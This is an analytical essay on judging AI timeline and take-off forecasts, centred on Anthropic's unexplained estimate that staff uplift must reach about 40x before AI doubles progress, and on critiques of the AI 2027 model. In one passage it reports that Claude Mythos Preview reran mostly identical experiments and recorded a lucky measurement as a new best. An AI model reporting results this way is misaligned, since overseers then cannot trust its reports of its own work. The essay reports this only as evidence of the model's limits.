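# How outsiders assess AI timelines and take-off forecasts, including developers' unpublished models

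## What these forecasts predict and what an outsider can check

People who forecast AI progress try to work out when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability, and how quickly they will then pass to the next level. AI companies publish such forecasts, as do independent research groups, academics who run surveys, and traders on prediction markets. Their answers lie decades apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report a survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. They also report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, and company leaders who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most valuable work as well as people) within one to four years. (Language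 models wrote most of the review's text, and human researchers checked it.)

Some of this spread comes from people using the same word for different things, and some may come from unequal evidence. An AI company knows how its unreleased models score on tests and how its researchers use them, but outsiders mostly do not.

### Timelines and take-off

A timelines forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated milestone. A take-off forecast predicts how fast AI will improve between two advanced milestones, usually from automated AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

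Suppose two forecasters both expect the milestone called Automated Coder in mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One forecaster expects superintelligence a year later and the other expects it in 2036, so they disagree about whether governments will have one year or eight to react to automated coding. Anyone who compared only their dates for Automated Coder would miss this disagreement.

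Real forecasters can also agree on the year one milestone will arrive and disagree about what will happen in the months after it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027, revised its forecasts after new evidence about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the update, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, everyone in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all of AI research without people, to arrive in 2027. The group gave a range of 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

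The researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra differ on both counts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt put parity in AI research at early 2031, compared with early 2030 for Cotra. Parity means that a company would do better to fire every human in the field than to go back to AI from 2020. For parity in the industries that sustain AI, including mining, construction and manufacturing, Greenblatt's date was late 2034 and Cotra's was mid-2032. The gap between them is therefore one year for the first milestone and more than two for the second, although Greenblatt's second milestone is somewhat harder to reach because it also includes the ability to win wars. Both sets of dates are from spring 2026 and predate the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts.

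Subtracting one median date from the other overstates the length of take-off, as Greenblatt points out. If two independent steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each step is one year. But both steps go quickly only 36% of the time, so the median for the two together is eleven years, and subtraction suggests that the second step takes ten. The effect is milder in Greenblatt's own forecast, where the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but the median wait between them is perhaps 1.75 years.

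### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research consists of finding ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems can now do some of each. If they speed up the work, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Modellers express this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. In the simplest case, computing power is fixed, AIs do all the research, and their number grows in step with software efficiency. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, and with r = 0.5 it takes twice as long. Actual research also needs computing power for experiments.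 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that shortages of this experiment compute, and the friction of fitting AI into real workplaces, could dampen the loop, though they still find at least some speed-up plausible.

### Time horizon and capability indices

Time horizon is the best-known measure of how far AI has come. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which tasks an AI completes. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* explains that an AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on average half the time on tasks that take humans four hours, however long the AI itself takes. The figure depends heavily on the tasks. In early 2026 Greenblatt estimated that, compared with METR's set, the 50% horizon was around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need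 few new ideas, and two or three times shorter on random internal tasks at AI companies. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. This is a serious objection to treating the number as a description of office work, but a weaker objection to using the trend to compare one model with the next.

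A capability index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it can still measure progress after models max out any single test. The most commonly used public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and growth at 15 points a year. A point has no natural meaning, although the AI Futures Project noticed that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. Forecasters watch the slope, since a steeper line means faster progress. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which METR used when it studied the company, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* The study also drew on non-public data, so readers have to guess how much of it to believe.

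### From brains to benchmarks

Early forecasters compared computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted in 1988 that machines would match it by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. The median estimate was 10^35 arithmetic operations, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra then projected how fast training budgets would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve, to find the year when the largest training run would be big enough. The result was about 2050, which a later update moved to about 2040.

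In that calculation, AI does not speed up its own development. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023, added this feedback loop. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He first estimated the gap in training compute between the two. He compared Cotra's requirement with the compute used to train the AI of the time, then reduced the difference because that AI seemed far from doing 20% of jobs. This gave a gap of at most nine factors of ten. The small difference in brain size between more and less able people suggested a gap of less than one. Davidson used a distribution from one to nine, peaking around four. In the model, AI did more and more of the research along the way, and the transition took about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later.

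A sample calculation reproduced in Astral Codex Ten shows why the end of the process goes so fast. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling is 100 times harder by the time human-level AI exists, it takes 4 million researcher-years. But a company that can train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of its hardware. Simple division gives a doubling in two weeks, while the original calculation gives roughly a month. The weak point is the assumption that research needs only researchers' labour. A hundred million researchers waiting for the same computing power to run experiments would get far less done.

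Both models are now out of date. Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected, and the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. More fundamentally, forecasters no longer need to use the brain as a yardstick. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the group's earlier work, keeps Davidson's feedback loop but estimates the computing power needed for automated coding by extending METR's time-horizon trend, because the group considers benchmark results better evidence than comparisons with neurons. In 2026 the group also began extending trends in company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers).

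### Five questions for any forecast

An assessor can put the same questions to a published model, a survey of staff or a remark by a chief executive:

1. Is the milestone defined?
2. Is the structure stated?
3. Can outsiders check the inputs?
4. Which assumption moves the answer most?
5. Has the method predicted anything?

The first thing to check in a forecast is how it defines the predicted event, because the definition can move the date by decades. The survey that gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before it could put the prediction's probability at about 6%. Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's *q1 2026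 timelines update*, a reader asked how anyone would know that Automated Coder had arrived, since no company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI. The conditions a forecast assumes are also part of its definition. The AI Futures Project did not make clear until mid-2026 that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

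By structure I mean nothing grander than which quantities feed into which.

The AI 2027 timelines model included a mistaken, implicit assumption that software research does not get harder as it goes on. The AI Futures Project noticed and fixed this only when it rebuilt the model. When a company executive gives only a date, the forecast may rest on the same mistake, but outsiders cannot check.

Some inputs to these forecasts are much easier to check than others. The AI Futures Project says openly that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, chose a factor of 2 for the present speed-up in coding. He based that on a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt for AI research labour as a whole. A reader can examine the METR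 study, but the survey depends on how well Anthropic's employees judge their own productivity, and readers must take Greenblatt's figure on trust.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its author had found that changing one of those 33 could by itself move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last. Someone who disagrees with the AI Futures Model's forecast should probably start with that parameter and leave most of the others alone.

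Few of these forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses, along with the lack of independent validation of influential models. Forecasters do grade their own predictions. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027, a respectable result for a scenario written in April 2025. Greenblatt reported having expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times METR's figure, but they turned out to be about 20 times that figure. These results mainly test forecasts of timelines. No one has yet observed a take-off from automated research to superintelligence, so accuracy in the early part of a scenario lends only modest support to the later part.

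### Three levels of access

How well an assessor can answer these questions depends on what evidence they can see. With public access alone, they can rerun the AI Futures Model on its website, changing the parameters to see how the dates move, and look up benchmark scores for released models. But released models lag behind the ones that companies use themselves. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that ability jumped once and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. That reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

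Private review by a third party lets a few outsiders see more, usually on terms the company has agreed to. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, with access to test scores, information about training and interviews with staff. It published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind one central estimate, the share of the recent speed-up that comes from AI. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The public then has to judge whether the reviewer is competent and independent, and saw enough, rather than whether the evidence itself is good.

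Companies keep some evidence internal. They may publish a conclusion drawn from it, or staff may pass on an impression, but outsiders cannot test either. Private information also influences forecasts that look public. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that some private information pointed towards somewhat shorter timelines, but he did not say what it was. Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity and individuals' privacy may justify showing some measurements only to auditors or key government officials.

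The boundaries between these levels change over time and differ between companies. Naam relied on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not released equally detailed data about how its staff use AI. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, by December 2026 OpenAI had published a measure of how well successive base models (the versions before any fine-tuning) predict text, and had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators.

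## Anthropic's 2026 speed-up estimate and the unpublished model it may imply

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at hacking, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of test results and risk assessments that the company publishes for each major model. In it, Anthropic briefly reported that technical staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. It also estimated that AI would double the overall pace of progress only when this uplift was roughly ten times larger. Anthropic did not publish the calculation, so anyone who wants to assess it has to work backwards from those two numbers.

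### The threshold of doubled progress

The estimate bears on a promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy lists levels of capability that call for stronger precautions, including one for automated research. Under the version in force in April 2026, Anthropic would reach that level if its models could replace its entire set of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also reach it if it observed or expected AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Moving twice as fast only by hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. Once over the threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work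 and complete ambitious security projects, among other things.

Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that readers could have taken an earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which it did not intend.

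That would have been a much lower threshold, as the same example shows. If researchers find improvements twice as fast but training compute grows as before, algorithms improve ninefold and compute threefold. Effective compute then grows 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of ordinary progress. To reach 81-fold growth, research has to run three times as fast. Researchers' productivity has to rise more than threefold, since research also needs computing power for experiments.

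The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a stricter threshold than the April version. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. A continued trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

### How Anthropic explained the jump

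Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic used to rule out automated research by testing models on a set of tasks, such as making low-level code run faster. Mythos Preview beat the human benchmarks on nearly all of them. On one task it produced a 399-fold speed-up, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. Other recent models also do well, so the tasks no longer show that a model lacks the ability to speed up research.

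Anthropic instead relied mainly on its own experience with the model, which staff had been using since late February. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic supported this with examples of the model's failures. In one, the model optimised a program, then ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher.

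This is good evidence about replacement but weaker evidence about acceleration, because a tool can speed up experts without replacing them. Anthropic considered that possibility and thought it unlikely. It argued that a doubling would require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones, and that staff would notice the latter. METR (2026) raised a related objection to an earlier Anthropic risk report, saying its overall argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

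Anthropic also checked whether its models had begun to improve faster. It fitted one straight line to the AECI scores of successive record-setting models before a chosen break and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the break. Taken at face value, this means the rate of improvement had roughly doubled or more. But the size of the change is very uncertain, because the later line depends on very few models and few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic accepted that improvement had sped up but argued that AI had not caused a doubling.

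Anthropic's most direct evidence was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. The company acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, although external reviewers received more of them. Researchers may also underrate indirect help, such as an assistant doing routine work and so giving them more time to think. Still, Anthropic only needs to show that AI did not double the pace, and indirect help would have to be very large to double it.

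The company added that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of building it, which earlier models would have assisted. Nobody had yet seen how Mythos Preview would affect work on its successors. This describes the graph correctly but is not very reassuring. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to the system card, pointed out that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

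Anthropic had also followed up several early reports from staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes some selection bias, since it followed up only the positive claims.

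Anthropic surveyed technical staff on the productivity uplift they experienced compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and found it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model", but argued that faster individual work does not speed up overall progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Using its "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output", it calculated an overall speed-up below 2x. It estimated that reaching 2x this way would require roughly ten times more uplift, or about 40x.

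The policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. This estimate is the only evidence in the system card that quantifies how Mythos Preview might affect the pace of later work, and it is also the least explained.

### Four meanings of uplift

Greenblatt replied the same month in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The post begins with the survey because outsiders could not tell what the 4x measured. Greenblatt distinguishes four things people might mean by uplift, which lead to very different conclusions.

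The most useful measure for forecasting is serial labour acceleration. It compares the company's present situation with one in which the company has no AI, or only the AI of 2020, but its staff do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. Serial labour acceleration is 4x if the company would be indifferent between the two when staff work four times as fast.

Parallel labour acceleration expresses the benefit of AI as an increase in the number of staff rather than in their speed. It is 4x if the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but four times as many staff, with a similar mix of skills and knowledge. Greenblatt considers this much less valuable than serial acceleration of the same size. Extra staff have to coordinate, and they cannot all work on the same step at once.

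Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It is easy to ask about, but the answer can mislead because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer might spend 40 hours with AI on work that would have taken 160 hours by hand, and honestly report a current work acceleration of 4x. But if 100 of those 160 hours were for charts, extra tests and small tools of almost no value to the company, the engineer could have delivered nearly everything that mattered in 60 hours without AI. The serial acceleration would then be only about 1.5x.

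The fraction of work done by AIs is the hardest measure to convert into anything else. Anthropic has since published such a figure. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company found in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development and collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. If AI simply removed 26% of a fixed workload, people would finish the rest in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35x. But the 26% could correspond to more or less than 1.35x, because the AI-led share may include work that nobody would have done by hand, and people may spend hours learning enough about a project to direct the AI.

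Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was producing a serial labour acceleration of 4x. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also had the impression that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

Greenblatt's forecasts depend heavily on which number is right. If Greenblatt came to believe that the serial acceleration was 4x, the median wait for Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3, and the median wait for parity in AI research would fall from five years to about 2.5. Almost all of this change would come from learning that AI was already further along than Greenblatt had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress from now on.

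### From uplift to overall speed-up

Greenblatt also questioned the 40x, and showed the arithmetic. If everyone worked X times faster and the company also had X times as much experiment compute, research should go X times faster. When only labour increases, research speeds up by less. Greenblatt uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which the inputs multiply together:

research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

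Each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI assistance, so 1 means no change. An exponent of 0.55 means that 1% more labour makes research about 0.55% faster. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress in Greenblatt's estimate, and larger training runs account for the other third. Faster research speeds up only the algorithmic part:

overall speed-up = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

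If labour is multiplied by 4 and experiment compute stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and overall progress by a factor of about 1.75. Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55x for labour gives an overall speed-up of only 1.18x.

Overall progress doubles when research speed reaches 2.5x, since two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. Labour must then be 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Model would put the labour needed at about 8x. Anthropic's 40x is five times that.

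Greenblatt says the exponents are guesses, and a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 would also be somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a doubling needs only 3.7x labour, so a true serial acceleration of 4x would already put Anthropic past its threshold. At 0.3, a doubling needs 21x labour, which is about half of 40x but five times the 4x that Anthropic reported. Someone could generously round that fivefold gap to an order of magnitude.

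Two limits of the formula matter for Anthropic's claim. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below about 30x, and it gives the speed-up at a single moment, before ideas become harder to find.

### Working backwards from 40x

With Greenblatt's central constants, 40 times as much labour makes research 7.6 times as fast and overall progress 5.4 times as fast. Even with a labour exponent of 0.3, overall progress is 2.35 times as fast. Several changes to the assumptions would bring this speed-up down to Anthropic's 2x.

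Labour might matter less than Greenblatt thinks. For 40x labour to make research 2.5 times as fast, the labour exponent has to be about 0.25, because 40^0.25 is about 2.5. Experiment compute would then have an exponent of 0.75, making it the main constraint on research. With these exponents, 4x labour makes research 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Research might account for a smaller share of progress. If research goes 7.6 times as fast but overall progress only doubles, the share must be about 15%, since 0.15 × 7.6 + 0.85 is about 2. A share that small is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, in which research advances explain a large jump. It is also far below the one-half share in the policy's example of ninefold growth, where algorithms and training compute contribute equally, though Anthropic offers that example only as an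 illustration.

Extra labour might also run into diminishing returns when experiment compute stays fixed. In a Cobb–Douglas function with Greenblatt's exponents, every doubling of labour makes research 1.46 times as fast, however long the queue for computing power has become. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function can drop this assumption:

research speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

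The elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ), describes how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of 1, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas. When the elasticity is near zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without more compute achieves almost nothing.

Anthropic's claim requires an elasticity of about 0.55, which makes ρ about −0.805. The elasticity matches the weight on labour by coincidence. At 40x labour, 40^ρ is 0.051, the bracket comes to 0.478, and research speed is 2.5x, as required. At 4x labour, 4^ρ is 0.328, the bracket comes to 0.630, and research speed is about 1.77x. Overall progress is then about 1.5x.

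In this version, the labour term in the bracket cannot fall below zero, however large labour becomes, so research speed never exceeds 2.7 and overall progress never exceeds 2.13x. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would barely push Anthropic over its own threshold unless they also had more computing power or learned to get more out of each experiment. Anyone who believed this would expect a much slower take-off than Greenblatt does.

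Two smaller changes in assumptions together explain Anthropic's estimate as well as one large change does. If the labour exponent is 0.3, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, and the research share is one half, as in the policy's example, doubling overall progress takes 39 times as much labour. On these assumptions, Anthropic's estimate is at the cautious end of the public range and needs no unusual theory to explain it.

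Greenblatt and Anthropic may also have been measuring different things. Anthropic defines a doubling by a whole year's progress, and it mentions diminishing returns in explaining why twice the headcount would not double the pace. Greenblatt's formula omits diminishing returns. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, and that the returns parameter r is 1, so efficiency is proportional to all research effort to date. A normal year then adds twice as much effort as all earlier years together. With 40x labour, research goes 7.6 times as fast, so the year adds about 15.2 times the earlier total and algorithms become 16.2 times as efficient. That is about 2.5 normal years of algorithmic progress, because 3^2.5 is close to 16. With Greenblatt's constants unchanged, overall progress for the year is then 2.0x. With r = 2, it would be 2.6x.

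| Assumption | Overall speed-up at 4x labour | Overall speed-up at 40x labour |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's central constants | 1.75x | 5.4x |
| Labour exponent of 0.25 | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| Research share of 15% | 1.2x | 2.0x |
| CES function with elasticity of about 0.55 | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| Labour exponent of 0.3 and research share of one half | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| Central constants, measured over a full year with r = 1 | 1.3x | 2.0x |

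Anthropic gave its result for 4x only as "below 2×", which is true of every row. A more precise figure would have helped outsiders a good deal, since 1.5x would point towards the CES function and 1.2x towards a small role for research. Anthropic's reference to a single elasticity suggests an even simpler model, in which overall progress is proportional to researcher output raised to a fixed power. That power must be about 0.19 for 40x to give 2x, and 4x then gives 1.3x.

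The survey may also have measured something other than labour in the formula's sense. Suppose the true serial acceleration was Greenblatt's 1.55x when staff reported 4x. If staff always overstate by the same factor, a reported 40x would mean a serial acceleration of 15.5x. If they overstate larger numbers more, so that the true value is always the same power of the reported one, it would mean only 3.2x. The 5.3x that Greenblatt requires for a doubling lies between these values. Anthropic and Greenblatt could therefore agree about how labour affects progress but be using different measures, with Anthropic using survey answers and Greenblatt using serial acceleration.

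Greenblatt allows for this reading and says it would be fair enough if Anthropic made it clear. The system card's wording counts somewhat against that reading. Anthropic says it combined the observed uplift with an elasticity of progress to researcher output, which sounds as though it treated the 4x as a real increase in output.

### Whether Anthropic has its own take-off model

Greenblatt infers from the gap between the public figures and 40x that Anthropic might have its own model of timelines or take-off. Such a model would differ substantially from the public ones and give less cause for concern, and Anthropic would be using it to make decisions. Greenblatt does not claim to have seen such a model or to know that one exists, but asks Anthropic, if it has one, to publish its modelling or let third parties review it privately.

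The system card partly supports the idea that Anthropic has an unpublished take-off model. Anthropic must have done some calculation to turn uplift into an overall speed-up, and that calculation contributed to a formal decision about risk. But a single elasticity would be enough for that calculation, and an employee could have produced the 40x figure in a spreadsheet in an afternoon. A take-off model also has to describe the feedback loop, and nothing Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview shows that it had modelled that.

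Even if the estimate's origin is that humble, it matters because it affects which warning signs Anthropic would expect. Suppose that AI enormously speeds up some research tasks and leaves others untouched, and that the mix of tasks stays the same. Staff can then work 5.3 times faster only if the untouched tasks previously took less than 19% of their time. For them to work 40 times faster, that share must be below 2.5%. Anthropic's estimate therefore implies that AI doubles the pace of progress only when it can do nearly everything researchers do, so the policy's two ways of reaching the threshold almost coincide. It would then be reasonable to treat the model's failure to replace senior staff as strong evidence that no doubling was near. On Greenblatt's estimate, a doubling could come while people still did a substantial part of the work, so the same failure would be much less reassuring.

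Later evidence has not settled which estimate is better. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. It also reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12x. Greenblatt's formula would turn 12x labour into 2.9x overall, but the 12x is self-reported and comes from the end of a period in which uplift was still rising.

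Anthropic may still publish the missing calculation. On the day METR published, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company planned to release its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers could test the 40x figure only if that analysis included the survey's definition of productivity, the assumed relationship between labour and experiment compute, and the period over which Anthropic measures a doubling.

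## AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler rival

Outsiders could assess AI 2027's models directly because the AI Futures Project published them, with their parameters, alongside the scenario in April 2025. By June a critic had found serious faults in the timelines model, and by the end of the year the project had replaced it.

AI 2027's timelines model predicted when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the AI alone must be as productive as the company would be if every coder were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The group's later headline milestone, Automated Coder, requires less efficiency.

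The model used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length a superhuman coder would have to handle. The other, benchmarks and gaps, estimated when AI would max out a research-engineering benchmark, then added time for the abilities it leaves out. The dispute over the time-horizon method matters more because the later model kept that method.

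### A curve that reaches infinity

If the time horizon grows exponentially, every doubling takes equally long. The authors thought that doublings might instead get easier, and they represented this by making each one take 10% less time than the one before. Suppose that the first takes 5 months. All the doublings together then take

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

An infinite number of doublings fits into a little over four years. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so the date is the same whether AI can do one-hour tasks today or only one-second tasks.

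The starting point affects when AI passes a finite target, but much less if each doubling is shorter than the last. An AI with a one-hour horizon needs seven doublings to reach 128 hours, or just over three working weeks. This takes 35 months if every doubling takes 5 months, and 26 months if the first takes 5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. An AI that starts at just under one second needs 19 doublings, which take 95 months at the constant pace and 43 months on the shrinking schedule. Starting with a horizon about 4,000 times shorter therefore adds five years at the constant pace and 17 months on the shrinking schedule.

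The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this behaviour a central objection in a long critique in June 2025. On this curve, the forecast depends heavily on the 10%, which is a guess, and hardly at all on the present time horizon, which is one of the few inputs that anyone has measured. With everything else at its median value, the time-horizon method gave September 2028 for the superhuman coder if growth was exponential and January 2027 if it was superexponential, with each doubling faster than the last.

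titotal also objected to how the code handled AI's help with research in the years before the superhuman coder. The model started from a small speed-up at present and assumed a large one at the milestone, so it needed some rule for the values in between. The rule matters because a generous one makes AI bring forward its own arrival.

### What the authors conceded and defended

The authors had discussed the model privately with titotal, and they accepted part of the criticism. The AI Futures Project has since confirmed that the code contained a bug in how it filled in those intermediate speed-ups. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. He also added an analysis of how much the results depended on superexponential growth.

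They kept the curve. Kokotajlo defends it by appealing to what a time horizon means. On the natural reading, an AI has a horizon of one week if a company should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than a week and use the AI for much shorter ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI one day must expect the trend to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

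I find this convincing, but it doesn't establish when the bend happens. The horizon could grow exponentially for another ten years and then jump. Kokotajlo accepts that a jump is possible, but replies that a forecaster who doesn't know when it will happen should still let its probability rise smoothly over time. That is reasonable, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 3%, or to think the bend has already begun rather than that it will start in 2035.

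Past results give the smooth curve only limited support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to them and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. But two separate straight lines predicted best across those three, and the change seemed to come from the arrival of reasoning models. The hyperbolic curve, which like the disputed one reaches infinity on a finite date, did less well. In December 2025 Kokotajlo himself leaned towards a similar explanation, that companies had begun to expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) very quickly in 2024 and could not keep multiplying it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute.

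A model of this kind mainly turns its authors' beliefs into dates. Readers who already doubted that an intelligence explosion was near had little reason to change their minds because of the AI 2027 simulation, but its publication showed them which belief to argue about.

### From coding to superintelligence in three stages

The AI Futures Model, released on 31 December 2025, covers timelines and take-off with one set of equations. It divides the process into three stages.

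Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can use 5% of a leading company's computing power to do as much as all the company's human coders could do without AI. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that full automation of coding requires, and the model simulates how quickly the company reaches it. In the simulation, growth in chips and staff may slow, AI assistance speeds up research, and doublings of the time horizon may become easier.

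The second stage automates research taste, which means skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with an Automated Coder can write the code for any experiment almost at once, but it doesn't have enough compute to run them all, so its choice of experiments matters more. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how scarce experiment compute is, how good the AI's taste already is when coding becomes fully automated, and how quickly it improves after that.

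In stage 3, AI improves itself without human help. Better coding adds less and less, so the speed of take-off depends mostly on taste. New ideas become harder to find, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. If the gains from taste outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas by enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last, even without more computing power or better coding. The authors call this a taste-only singularity.

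An AI with better research taste needs fewer experiments to get the same result, which partly answers the objection that waiting for computing power would halt take-off. The forecast then depends on taste, however, which nobody had measured well. Kokotajlo considered this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less for take-off than for timelines.

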